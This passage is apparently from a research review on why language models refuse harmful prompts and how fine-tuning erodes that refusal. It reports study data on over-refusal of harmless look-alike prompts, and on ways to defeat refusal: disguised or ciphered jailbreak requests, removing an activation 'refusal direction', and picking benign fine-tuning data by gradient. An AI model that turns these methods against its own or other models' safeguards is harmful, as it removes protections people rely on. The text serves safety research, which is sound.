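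Under the margin explanation, the push from harmful prompts should weaken exponentially once the model refuses them confidently. The condition compares the push inside the ten directions with the push outside them, so weakening both by the same factor would not affect it. The condition's persistence is therefore not evidence for or against exponential weighting.

### How well one phrase stands in for refusal

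Measuring the log-probability of a single opening phrase takes less compute. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) tested "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 11,000 prompts with labeled responses. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals. Its log-probability predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.764, which means that a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

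Habibi and colleagues also fitted a linear formula that predicts the score from 75 internal features. On harmful prompts alone, the best cutoff between refusals and answers was about −28. With it, the formula classified 67.3% of new harmful prompts correctly, compared with 62.6% for always guessing refusal. Taken literally, a score of −28 is a probability of less than one in a trillion, yet the model's average probability of opening with "I can't" on harmful prompts was 63%. An average of log-probabilities can be very low when some prompts have tiny probabilities, so zero has no special meaning on this scale.

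That weak result doesn't rule out a linear refusal boundary. The formula used a small set of features from one layer and was fitted to the log-probability rather than to refusal. The linear classifier in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, which used the model's activations, did much better.

Indirect evidence also suggests that some margins are close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same trained version of Gemma-2-9B twice on 256 harmless prompts, using the same hardware, precision and software and always choosing the most likely next token. For 18 prompts, the response changed from a refusal to an answer. Tiny numerical differences can cause this only if two continuations are almost tied at some point in the response, so about 7% of these prompts were probably very close to the boundary.

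These results are all consistent with the margin explanation, but none of them tests its more specific claims. That would require comparing margins on memorized and new exceptions, or tracking how margins and weights grow during training, and none of these studies does either.

### Distance between safe and harmful prompts

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, measured how far apart safe and harmful prompts are in a model's activations. They built an artificial language in which each prompt combined an operation with a string of symbols. Whether a prompt counted as unsafe depended on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" and harmful with "bomb". They trained small transformers to follow these instructions, then to answer unsafe ones with a null token. For the second step, they compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, which directly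 lowers the probability of unwanted answers.

After safety training, safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated them more than SFT did, and a learning rate of 0.0001 separated them more than one of 0.00001. The unsafe cluster also stretched along a single direction, which accounted for about 62% of its total spread by the study's measure, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B chat models showed similar separation when compared with their pretrained versions, but those comparisons include everything Meta did after pretraining, so they can't isolate the effect of safety training.

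Separation between harmful and harmless prompts is consistent with growing margins but does not prove that margins are growing. Suppose a linear classifier with a weight of 1 separates harmful prompts at +1 from harmless ones at −1. Raising the weight to 10 gives every prompt a margin of 10 without moving the prompts. Keeping the weight at 1 and moving the prompts to +10 and −10 gives the same margins. The original max-margin theorem covers only the first case because it assumes fixed data points. A deep network can increase its margins either way, and squared loss can also push the classes apart.

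Jain and colleagues then took the difference between the weights before and after safety training, multiplied it by a number above 1, and added it to the original weights. Models trained by SFT became more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) while performing just as well on safe inputs. We would expect this from a linear classifier late in training, when its weights mostly grow along a fixed direction. Since margins grow like the logarithm of training time, doubling the update would be equivalent to squaring the training time. But scaling up any update that increases refusal should strengthen refusal further, whether or not the update points toward the widest margin.

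### The same separation from different losses

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) provide a sharper test in *f-GRPO & Beyond* because they trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with many losses. They measured the Bhattacharyya distance between safe and harmful prompts, which is minus the logarithm of how much the two distributions overlap. The distance was 2.48 before training and larger in all 22 trained versions.

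They also measured how often attacks succeeded, using prompts with optimized attack strings and harmful prompts from the SALAD benchmark. The table shows some of the versions. Those labeled "direct" learned from fixed examples of preferred and rejected answers, while those labeled "sampled" learned from their own answers, scored by a reward model. GRPO is the standard method of the sampled kind.

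| Training loss | Distance | Optimized attacks succeeding | SALAD attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (sampled) | 4.62 | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| DPO (direct) | 5.77 | 37.2% | 78.9% |
| Pearson χ² (sampled) | 6.31 | 1.5% | 17.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon (direct) | 9.14 | 16.7% | 54.0% |
| Hellinger (direct) | 10.89 | 11.5% | 38.7% |
| Pearson χ² (direct) | 17.33 | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Total variation (direct and sampled) | 18.04 | 3.4% | 30.0% |

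Separation and robustness usually rose together. Across the 22 versions, the rank correlation between distance and SALAD attack success was about −0.76. But some exceptions were large. The sampled χ² version had barely more separation than DPO, yet SALAD attacks succeeded against it about a fifth as often. The version with the greatest separation was less robust to those attacks than several versions with less separation.

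Haldar and colleagues' results also test the max-margin prediction, though they didn't set out to do this. Let m be the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, times a constant, with the sign reversed for rejected answers. The paper's formulas then reduce, apart from constants, to e^(−m) for the direct Hellinger loss on each answer and ln(1 + e^(−m)) for the Jensen–Shannon loss. These are the exponential and logistic losses of the max-margin theorem. In a linear model with separable data, gradient descent on either loss converges to the same direction. But SALAD attacks succeeded 39% of the time after training with one loss and 54% with the other, so the two runs evidently did not reach the same solution.

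The χ² loss fits the margin explanation even less well. For a preferred answer the loss is −m, so its slope is the same for easy examples as for difficult ones. (For a rejected answer, the slope drops to zero once m reaches 2.) The loss therefore doesn't gradually concentrate training on the examples closest to the boundary. Yet the direct χ² version had a distance of 17.33, the second largest of all, and none of the optimized attacks succeeded against it. Wide separation therefore doesn't require an exponential tail. It may depend more on how far training moves the model, since a constant slope keeps changing the model after the logistic loss's slope would have started to shrink.

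### Same prompts, different refusals

The clearest evidence on shortcuts comes from *Refuse without Refusal*, which fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. Only the responses to the harmful prompts varied. They contained a stock refusal, an explanation, or a refusal followed by an explanation. The explanations were either generic or named what the user had asked for.

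Two benchmarks tested the results for two of the models. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and the safe part of XSTest contains look-alikes.

| Response in training | Llama-3.1-8B complies: harmful | Llama-3.1-8B complies: look-alikes | Mistral-7B complies: harmful | Mistral-7B complies: look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then explanation | 2% | 39% | 1% | 49% |
| Refusal only | 3% | 48% | 5% | 56% |
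| Generic explanation | 3% | 66% | 4% | 69% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 71% | 4% | 75% |
| Explanation naming the request | 4% | 80% | 6% | 83% |

After training on both a refusal and an explanation, Llama refused to help blow up a balloon. After training on explanations alone, it gave instructions for the balloon but still warned against blowing up a house.

This result conflicts with the simplest version of the margin explanation, which treats each prompt as a point labeled "refuse" or "answer". The points and labels were identical in every row, so the max-margin solution should have been identical too. A version with a separate margin for each token is consistent with the result, because different responses impose different constraints. To produce an opening that is the same for every harmful prompt, the model only has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and alarming words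 may be enough for that, whereas it has to identify the request to write an explanation that mentions counterfeiting or explosives.

That resembles the earlier theoretical result that training a network to predict the cluster, not just the class, makes it more robust. But the theory was about robustness to small shifts, which explanations did little to improve here. On four benchmarks of jailbreak-style prompts, Llama complied 20% of the time after training on explanations alone and 21% after training on refusals with explanations. For Mistral, the figures were 15% and 16%. Comparing generic explanations with specific ones would match the theory more closely, but those tests didn't include that comparison.

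The position of the refusal also mattered. Llama complied with 39% of look-alikes in XSTest when training responses opened with the refusal, 58% when it came in the middle, and 60% when it came at the end. The token-order view predicts this difference, but a theory that assigns one margin to the whole reply does not.

### Do models memorize the exceptions?

The safety examples in *Refuse without Refusal* were responses to unsafe prompts, and the ordinary instructions were not chosen to sound dangerous. In the graph-paper example, removing the video-game question made alarming wording count as evidence for refusal. Habibi and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned a model on 100 refusals and 100 answers to ordinary instructions. On a test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, refusals rose from 74 to 97 for the harmful prompts, but also from 4 to 38 for the harmless ones.

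They then removed training pairs that seemed to mainly affect unrelated features. One was a crude anatomical question paired with a refusal, which mostly affected a feature for ordinary requests for information. Retraining without the pairs that human reviewers flagged left refusals of harmful prompts at 96 and reduced refusals of harmless ones to 28. In a max-margin classifier, removing a few examples matters only if some of them are support vectors. But they ran this only once and didn't compare it with removing pairs at random, and removing misleading examples would improve almost any classifier.

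Adding look-alikes to the training set had the opposite effect from leaving them out, as both the margin explanation and statistical skew predict. Chen and colleagues included 100 look-alikes, and the effect extended to prompts outside the training set. On two benchmarks that supplied no training examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance rose from 76% to 92% and from 72% to 88%. Refusals of harmful requests changed little.

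This counts against the strongest form of the shortcut argument, because Llama learned something that carried over to new look-alikes, while the classifier in Puli and colleagues' model only memorized its exceptions. Their theorem doesn't strictly apply, though, because look-alikes made up a fifth of the training set, which is more than the theorem allows. Llama's extensive earlier training also probably helped it represent harmfulness. A direct test would use far fewer look-alikes and compare the margins on training look-alikes with the margins on new ones.

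Chen and colleagues also trained with the part of each look-alike's gradient that lay in the ten main directions of the harmful gradients removed. This lowered the average refusal margin on new look-alikes by 0.025 to 0.055 more than ordinary SFT did. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, compliance on the hardest benchmark rose from 66% to 72%. The data and labels were the same, so only the path of training differed. A constraint on the updates can also change the limit, but the effect appeared after roughly 600 steps, which makes the short-training view a more natural explanation than a new max-margin solution.

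### Harmful requests in disguise

If refusal depends on wording, a model should answer harmful requests in unfamiliar forms and refuse harmless ones that contain familiar alarming words. Nguyen and colleagues tested for both errors in three models, which they trained from the pretrained versions. The training methods were SFT, SFT with written-out reasoning before the decision (Ra-SFT), and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds a comparison between preferred and rejected answers to SFT. Each cell in the table gives the share of 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak that drew an unsafe answer, then the share of 250 harmless look-alikes that the model refused.

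| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Ra-SFT | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

After SFT, Llama answered almost half of the disguised harmful requests and refused about 60% of the harmless look-alikes. Reliance on alarming wording would produce this pattern. That reliance could equally come from a max-margin solution or from stopping training before the limit, and there are no duplication experiments to distinguish the two. Some unsafe answers may also have had other causes, since disguised requests often include instructions that compete with refusing.

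A second benchmark, StrongREJECT, supplied 60 prompts in each of seven forms. One was a direct request, and the others included role-play, a request for a Wikipedia article, text without vowels, and a cipher that replaces each letter with another. Across all seven forms, Llama answered unsafely 65.5% of the time before training, 34.3% with SFT, 6.7% with Ra-SFT and 1.2% with ORPO. For Gemma, the rates were 72.1%, 31.0%, 7.9% and 0.0%. SFT left these two models especially vulnerable to role-play and similar framings, while Qwen's remaining weakness was encoded text.

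Jain and colleagues simulated a change in language in a controlled setting. Some operations in their artificial language had two names with the same meaning, and safety training used only one of them. Using the other name was among their stronger attacks. Successful attacks also produced activations closer to those of safe prompts, and the safety update had little effect on those activations. This is consistent with the margin explanation, because a request whose features never appeared in safety training adds nothing to the refusal score. Any method that learns only from the features in its training data has the same limitation.

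### One direction for many prompts

The theory of small shifts predicts that a single shift in a model's representation can defeat refusal for many unrelated kinds of harm. Habibi and colleagues tested something close to this while choosing which layer to study. In each layer, they computed the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. In layer 10, reducing each activation's component along this direction ended refusal on all 16 harmful test prompts, and adding the direction caused refusal on about 94% of harmless ones.

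This matches the prediction about a shared direction but doesn't show that the shift was small. Habibi and colleagues subtracted 2.1 times the component, which more than reversed it, because that amount worked reliably. We would also expect a shared direction if the model had learned one stock response for all harmful prompts. These studies don't test the more distinctive prediction about how the required shift depends on the number of kinds of request in training.

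Their comparison of layers also shows why separation is an imperfect substitute for a margin. Layer 7 separated harmful and harmless prompts slightly better than layer 10, but removing its direction left 56% of refusals in place. Layer 8 separated them almost as well, and adding its direction never caused a refusal. The rest of the network can therefore use two layers' directions differently even when both layers separate the prompts about equally well.

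One result from Jain and colleagues seems to contradict the prediction that the boundary is nearby. They measured how quickly the model's highest output score changed with the input. Safety training lowered this rate for unsafe prompts and raised it for safe ones. The rate for unsafe prompts fell more under DPO and unlearning, and models trained with those methods were also harder to attack. A larger margin and a flatter score should put the boundary further away.

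But we can't always tell from the rate at one point how close the boundary is. In the example from Vardi and colleagues, the units at their thresholds contributed nothing to the slope at a training point (by the usual convention for ReLU units), yet a small step reversed the classification. A better test would be to measure the shortest step that actually changes a refusal into an answer.

### What margins predict about training objectives

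In the table of disguised requests, ORPO led to fewer unsafe answers and fewer refusals of look-alikes than SFT in all three models. Raising every refusal margin by the same amount would reduce unsafe answers but increase refusals of look-alikes, so ORPO did more than make the models refuse more often.

In a linear model trained to the limit on the same preferred answers, adding ORPO's comparison to SFT should make no difference. Suppose SFT has given every token of a refusal a margin of s over the alternatives. The first token where a rejected answer differs from the refusal then has a probability of at most about e^(−s), so the refusal already beats the rejected answer by about s or more. SFT already meets the constraint that the comparison adds, so the max-margin solution stays the same. This is an inference from the losses, and it requires each prompt to have one consistent answer.

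The measured differences conflict with that prediction, but the methods were trained on different data, which would give different max-margin solutions. SFT and Ra-SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from the full safety dataset because it needed rejected answers. Even with matched data, the differences might only mean that training stopped early, when ORPO's comparison of preferred and rejected answers can still supply a large part of the gradient.

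Nguyen and colleagues also compared refusal directions. In all three models, training moved the direction away from the pretrained model's, and the SFT and ORPO directions remained closer to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction. In Gemma's later layers, the angle between the SFT and ORPO directions grew from about 37 to 44 degrees (cosines of 0.8 and 0.72).

They then copied activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affected refusal. In Llama trained with SFT, the largest effect came from an attention head that suppressed refusal. With Ra-SFT, it came from a late feed-forward layer that promoted refusal, and with ORPO, the effects were spread over several such layers. The pattern varied between models, and Qwen relied mainly on feed-forward layers under every method.

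Margin theory is consistent with Ra-SFT being the outlier. An Ra-SFT model writes out its reasoning before it decides whether to refuse, so the constraint on refusing applies after the reasoning, when different features are available. SFT and ORPO both train the model to decide at the start of its answer. But the theory doesn't predict which components would carry out the decision, and it would have fit much smaller differences equally well. Ra-SFT also changed the training text, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

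### The direction nobody has tracked

A more direct test would follow the refusal direction during training and check whether it turns toward the support vector solution. None of the studies here did this, and Nguyen and colleagues leave how refusal evolves over time to future work.

The usual way of finding the refusal direction is not enough for this test, because the max-margin theorem describes the end of training and the usual method gives a direction that resembles the beginning of training in a linear classifier. The method subtracts the average harmless prompt from the average harmful one. In the graph-paper example, this gives (6.5, 1.5), which is 13 degrees from the max-margin direction. Gradient descent from zero weights takes its first step in the same direction as (6.5, 1.5), because every example has equal weight in that step and the two classes are the same size.

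Researchers would instead need to find the direction the model uses, by calculating how the refusal margin changes with the activations in a layer that controls refusal. At each checkpoint, they could fit a support vector machine to the same layer's activations on the training prompts and measure the angle between the two directions. They would have to refit it each time because training changes the activations. If margin maximization shapes refusal, the model's direction should turn away from the difference between average activations and toward the support vector solution, and the normalized margin should rise.

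The choice of prompts would matter, because the max-margin direction and the difference between averages can coincide. If all the prompts were perpendicular and equally long, every one would be a support vector, and the two directions would be the same for classes of equal size. Duplicating some of the prompts would separate the directions. In the graph-paper example, using ten copies of the video-game question moves the difference between averages from 13 degrees to 7 degrees away from the max-margin direction, which doesn't change. Training one model on the original prompts and another on the set with duplicates would show which direction refusal follows.

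## Does later training erode refusal as margins predict?

Papers on benign fine-tuning usually credit *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) with the finding that it weakens refusal. The margin explanation predicts that refusal will weaken most when later examples push against it, when the update is large, and when the new data contain no refusals. Almost any theory in which two tasks share weights would predict roughly the same, so only more detailed results could support the margin explanation in particular.

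### Which harmless examples do damage

If erosion depends on the angle between gradients, researchers should be able to identify the damaging examples in a benign dataset before training on it. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) did this in *What Is in Your Safe Data?* According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they selected 100 benign examples whose gradients pointed towards those of harmful examples and away from those of safe ones. After fine-tuning on this selection, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

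The choice of examples mattered much less when Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, since even the examples least similar to harmful data did serious damage. When they fine-tuned the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, attack success fell from 6.2% to 2.4%. The two studies used different models and settings, but their results plausibly mean that the angle matters most when the update is small, and that a large enough update does damage at almost any angle.

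The projection picture also implies that the angle is not enough by itself. In sequential max-margin with examples of length 1, the refusal margin changes by

(1 − starting margin of the later example) × (cosine with the refusal example)

If either factor is zero, the later example does no damage.

*Safety Offset Learning* found that fine-tuning erodes refusal under two conditions, which resemble the two factors in this formula. It fine-tuned chat models on harmless prompts they tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Harmful compliance rose substantially only if the answers opposed a strong existing tendency to refuse and no surface property of the prompts could resolve the conflict. When such a property exists, a model can learn to disregard it without changing the rest of its refusal behavior.

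In one pair of datasets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused 94% of the prompts in the dataset with a shortcut and 91% in the one without. It failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests after training on the first and 69% after training on the second. Removing the shortcut did little on its own. After training on another dataset that had no shortcut, but whose prompts the model initially refused only 33% of the time, it failed to refuse 11% of harmful requests. Across nine datasets, the initial refusal rate had almost no correlation (0.10) with how much training eroded refusal. Each result comes from a single run, so only the large differences are informative.

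A linear classifier with two coordinates can reproduce this contrast. The first coordinate measures features that a prompt shares with harmful requests, and the second measures a surface cue that harmful requests lack. With weights (1, 1), a harmful prompt at (1, 0) and two harmless prompts at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) all have a refusal score of 1. Suppose training makes the smallest weight change that lowers one harmless prompt's score to −1. If that prompt is (0.2, 0.8), which is mostly the cue, the new weights are about (0.41, −1.35), and the classifier still refuses the harmful prompt. If it is (0.8, 0.2), the new weights are about (−1.35, 0.41), and the classifier complies with the harmful prompt. The initial refusal scores are equal and both updates have a length of about 2.4, so the outcomes differ only because the updates are at different angles to the harmful prompt.

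*Safety Offset Learning* also varied the strength of the conflict while keeping the answers fixed. Four sets of 100 examples shared the same topics and answers, but Llama initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts. A judge scored the harmfulness of its answers to dangerous requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.01 before training and 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 after training on the respective sets. This agrees with the prediction that examples the model initially gets wrong cause most of the erosion. However, the prompts that Llama refused more often may also have resembled harmful requests more closely, so the angle may have changed too. Squared loss would also give more influence to examples far from their targets, so the result isn't evidence of an exponential tail.

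The same reasoning may explain why examples selected by gradient did less damage in this paper. Llama initially refused only 2% of the prompts in such a selection, and training on them raised its harmfulness score to 1.59. The score was 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data and 2.82 after training on the paper's own data, which had ten times as many examples as the selection.

Direct measurements of the angle fit less well. After 25 steps, the update from the damaging data had a cosine of 0.14 with the update from one harmful dataset and 0.30 with the update from another. The same examples with their original prompts did almost no damage, yet their cosines were nearly as high, at 0.11 and 0.29. The gaps were wider (0.13 against 0.04, and 0.23 against 0.20) in the 5% of weights where the damaging and ordinary updates differed most, but selecting weights by that difference tends to widen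 any gap. Refusal may depend on a component of the update too small to affect the overall angle. If so, the relevant angle is between the update and the refusal gradients, and these figures don't measure it.

In a smaller Llama model, training on one dataset with a shortcut raised harmful compliance early on, but most of the increase had disappeared by step 300. That later decline could not be predicted from the first gradient. The margin explanation could account for it if the update first spreads over everything the examples share and then turns towards a smaller-norm solution that relies on the shortcut. Changes in the network's features during training could also produce this recovery.

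### How far the weights move

Angles measured before training are useful only while the gradients stay roughly the same. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how long that lasts. They studied facts rather than refusals, but their margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer, has the same form as a refusal margin. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights using LoRA and SGD, and measured how small changes to the weights affected each fact's margin later in the run.

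These measurements predicted the effects of new, small weight changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on them failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any Su and Zhang had used to validate the method.

Upper bounds on the probability that a fact's margin would reach zero were more successful. A simplified bound, which assumed that each margin's sensitivity to the weights stayed constant, failed in 14 of 112 conditions. On all 34 facts where it failed, the effect of changing sensitivity could be at least as large as the margin's distance from the boundary. A bound that allowed for changing sensitivity held in every condition. First-order calculations could therefore guarantee that some facts would probably survive, but could not predict how others would be lost.

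The projection formula has the same limitation, because it assigns each example a fixed vector. The optimizer also matters, because the responses stayed proportional to the size of the change for the whole run under SGD, but only for about the first ten steps under Adam, which is closer to what developers use.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained a model on harmful answers and recorded the direction in which its weights moved. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly and measured how far its weights moved in that direction. While this distance grew from 0 to 6, a safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1.

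A margin that falls steadily would also produce a slow start and a sudden collapse. If the refusal margin starts at 4.6 and each stage of training lowers it by 2.3, the probability of refusing goes from 99% to 91%, then to 50%, then to 9%. The slowing drift also fits this explanation, because the gradients shrink as the model learns the later examples. But the curvature explanation predicts a late collapse too, so these measurements can't distinguish between the two.

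The collapse can also come early. Springer and colleagues cite runs on Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which refusal of adversarial prompts dropped sharply within five steps. Different step sizes could explain the difference in timing, so the distance the weights move is a better measure than the number of steps.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive the same kind of threshold without using margins. They follow the probability p that a model's response is acceptable, and show that a small update changes it in proportion to

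p × (1 − p)

at each point in the response. This factor is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5, so the same push has 25 times the effect on an uncertain model. In a model that can only refuse or comply, the factor is also the slope of the refusal probability against the refusal margin. The two descriptions therefore agree about the threshold.

A single refusal score leaves out how varied a model's refusals are, which can affect how strongly later training erodes them. Raising the probability of a target word lowers the probabilities of the words the model would otherwise have produced. If a model always refuses in the same words, the whole reduction falls on those words, but if it has several ways to refuse, the reduction is spread among them. In the simplest version of the theory, where each token affects only itself, the resulting push against refusal is proportional to the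 sum of the squared probabilities of the refusal tokens. That sum is 1 if the model always opens with the same word and 1/8 if it is equally likely to open with any of eight. Huang and colleagues report training runs consistent with this, in which less varied safety data led to stronger reversals.

It might explain an odd result from Guo and colleagues. The table shows attack success in versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca.

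| Extra safety training beforehand | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 refusals | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 refusals | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Refusals eroded more in the model trained on 256 extra refusals than in the model trained on none, in every column. If the extra refusals had only raised the refusal margin, they should have reduced the erosion. Training on a small set of explicit refusals may have made the model's refusals more uniform and so easier to train away, although Guo and colleagues didn't test this. Increasing the number of refusals about fortyfold gave some protection, which fits the prediction that margins grow slowly with more safety training.

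The LoRA columns support the prediction about update size, since 5,000 examples did more damage than 100 in all three versions. The full fine-tuning columns are harder to interpret. In the standard model, training on 5,000 examples cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that has lost so much ability may also give fewer usable answers to harmful requests. Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning doesn't isolate update size, because the learning rates and batch sizes also differed.

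### Looking for the place where refusal fails

If later training erodes refusal by moving the weights against a refusal direction, blocking movement in that direction should protect refusal. Wang and colleagues looked for such a direction by giving the same starting model extra safety training with DPO. Harmless fine-tuning hardly moved the weights along it, forwards or backwards. This seems to contradict the projection picture, which predicts backward movement. But the safety direction came from DPO, whereas the harmful direction and the harmless run both came from supervised fine-tuning. Some of the harmless run's similarity to harmful training may reflect what all supervised fine-tuning has in common.

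Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025) tested five models from the Llama and Qwen families more systematically. They took the difference between each model's weights before and after alignment, and found the directions that accounted for most of it. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on math problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. The directions contained no more of the harmful updates than of the useful ones, and no more of either than random directions did. Updates along the alignment directions affected behavior somewhat more than updates along random ones, but they increased the effects of both useful and harmful training. In Llama-3.2 1B, for example, keeping 75% of the alignment directions after harmful training gave a harmfulness score of 3.66, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two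 random choices of directions.

They also mixed harmful examples into the math data, at 20% of the total, and removed the alignment directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell, but no faster than when they removed random directions, and math ability fell faster. In a separate comparison of harmful, useful and safety updates, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

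This counts against defenses that protect a fixed set of directions, but it tests the margin explanation less directly. The directions that account for most of an alignment update may not be the ones that affect refusal most, because alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions and write in a certain style. Even dedicated safety training teaches other harmless answers along with refusals. The projection formula depends on the refusal gradient, which can be a small part of either update.

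*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) instead uses a direction defined by the model's history. It proposes that long early training establishes dominant behaviors and that alignment is a shallow displacement from them, so the model tends to drift back during later fine-tuning. In the model's activations, the cosine between this drift and a "reversion direction" was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along this direction cut harmfulness at step 100 from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task.

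The intervention is better evidence than the cosines. The paper compared the cosines with those of random directions, which is a weak baseline because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular to almost everything. The reduction in harmfulness shows that movement along the reversion direction contributed to the damage, but not why training moved that way, and the paper doesn't claim that this is the only safety direction. The max-margin limit also doesn't predict a pull towards earlier behavior, since that limit depends only on the later data. Over a short run, though, a margin account could still explain the direction as the one in which the later examples conflict with refusal.

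The internal evidence suggests that refusal can fail in at least two ways. In the models of Guo and colleagues, a compliance signal overtook the refusal signal without erasing it. In a linear classifier, this would be like moving the threshold without moving the points. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) found that the points themselves, the activations for harmful and benign prompts, became less separated. They measured the distance between the two groups' averages relative to the spread within each group. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced this separation in most layers, and reduced it more when more of the data was harmful.

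The difference in data probably matters, since the model's harmful score rose to 40.38% when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful but was only 3.07% with clean Alpaca data. The loss of separation is therefore weak evidence about whether benign fine-tuning erodes refusal. It would be more relevant if it also occurred with clean data and left refusals intact, as the margin explanation predicts for unrelated training.

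Tan and colleagues then restored the separation while compressing the model to lower numerical precision. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations at each layer and applied a logistic loss that pushed harmful prompts further onto the correct side of its boundary. The harmful score, averaged over five datasets with different shares of harmful examples, fell from 37.34% to 7.64%. Widening an internal margin can therefore restore refusal, whether or not a shrinking margin caused the failure.

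### What replay preserves

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) test replay in the most detail, in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models with LoRA on code, then German summaries, then science questions, and repeated this with the tasks rearranged, for six orders in total. Without replay, compliance with harmful requests rose in every order, from 52.1% to an average of 68.7% in Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama.

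The effect of a task depended on what came before it. Llama's harmful compliance rose to only 10.4% when it learned the science questions first, but finished at an average of 47.7% when it learned them last. We would expect this if the earlier tasks had already brought many refusal margins close to zero. Some later tasks also restored refusals. In one order, Mistral's harmful compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9% while it learned code, but stayed above the original rate.

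For replay, they mixed 500 safety examples (350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with answers) into each task's 5,000 examples. Supervised replay trained the model on these responses with cross-entropy. Logit matching instead penalized the squared difference between the model's token scores and the original model's scores on the same text. The table shows averages over three of the orders. The look-alikes in it are harmless prompts from XSTest.

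| Replay | Mistral complies: harmful | Mistral refuses: look-alikes | Llama complies: harmful | Llama refuses: look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no later training | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| None | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Supervised | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Logit matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Replay protected refusal, as the margin explanation predicts. After supervised replay of 350 refusals, neither model complied with any AdvBench request, so the protection extended beyond the replayed prompts. Both models also learned the later tasks about as well as they did without replay, so the constraints from the refusal data and the later training data were compatible in practice.

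Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two kinds of replay, using harmful prompts that each original model already refused, so both methods favored refusal on those prompts. Logit matching gives the scores a finite target, whereas supervised replay uses cross-entropy, which can keep raising the refusal margin. Supervised replay cut Mistral's rate of harmful compliance far below its original level, and on a harder set of look-alikes it raised refusals from 13.0% to 66.4%. Both changes would follow if refusal margins grew on the replayed prompts and on similar ones.

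This result comes closest to showing that the tail of the loss matters, but supervised replay and logit matching also had different training targets, which could explain the result instead. The stored refusals came from a dataset rather than from the models, so supervised replay taught new responses, while logit matching preserved the model's own next-token probabilities.

It also can't test the prediction that the benefit of replay depends on the logarithm of its share, because the number of replayed examples never changed. A smaller comparison changed the mixture to equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. In two orders with Mistral, using both kinds of replay, this reduced refusals of the harder look-alikes by 11 to 15 points and raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points. Cutting the refusals in the mixture from 350 to 250 should lower the refusal margin late in training by about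 ln(350/250), or 0.34, which would lower the probability of refusing by at most 8 points. The observed change is similar in size, but almost any theory would predict its direction.

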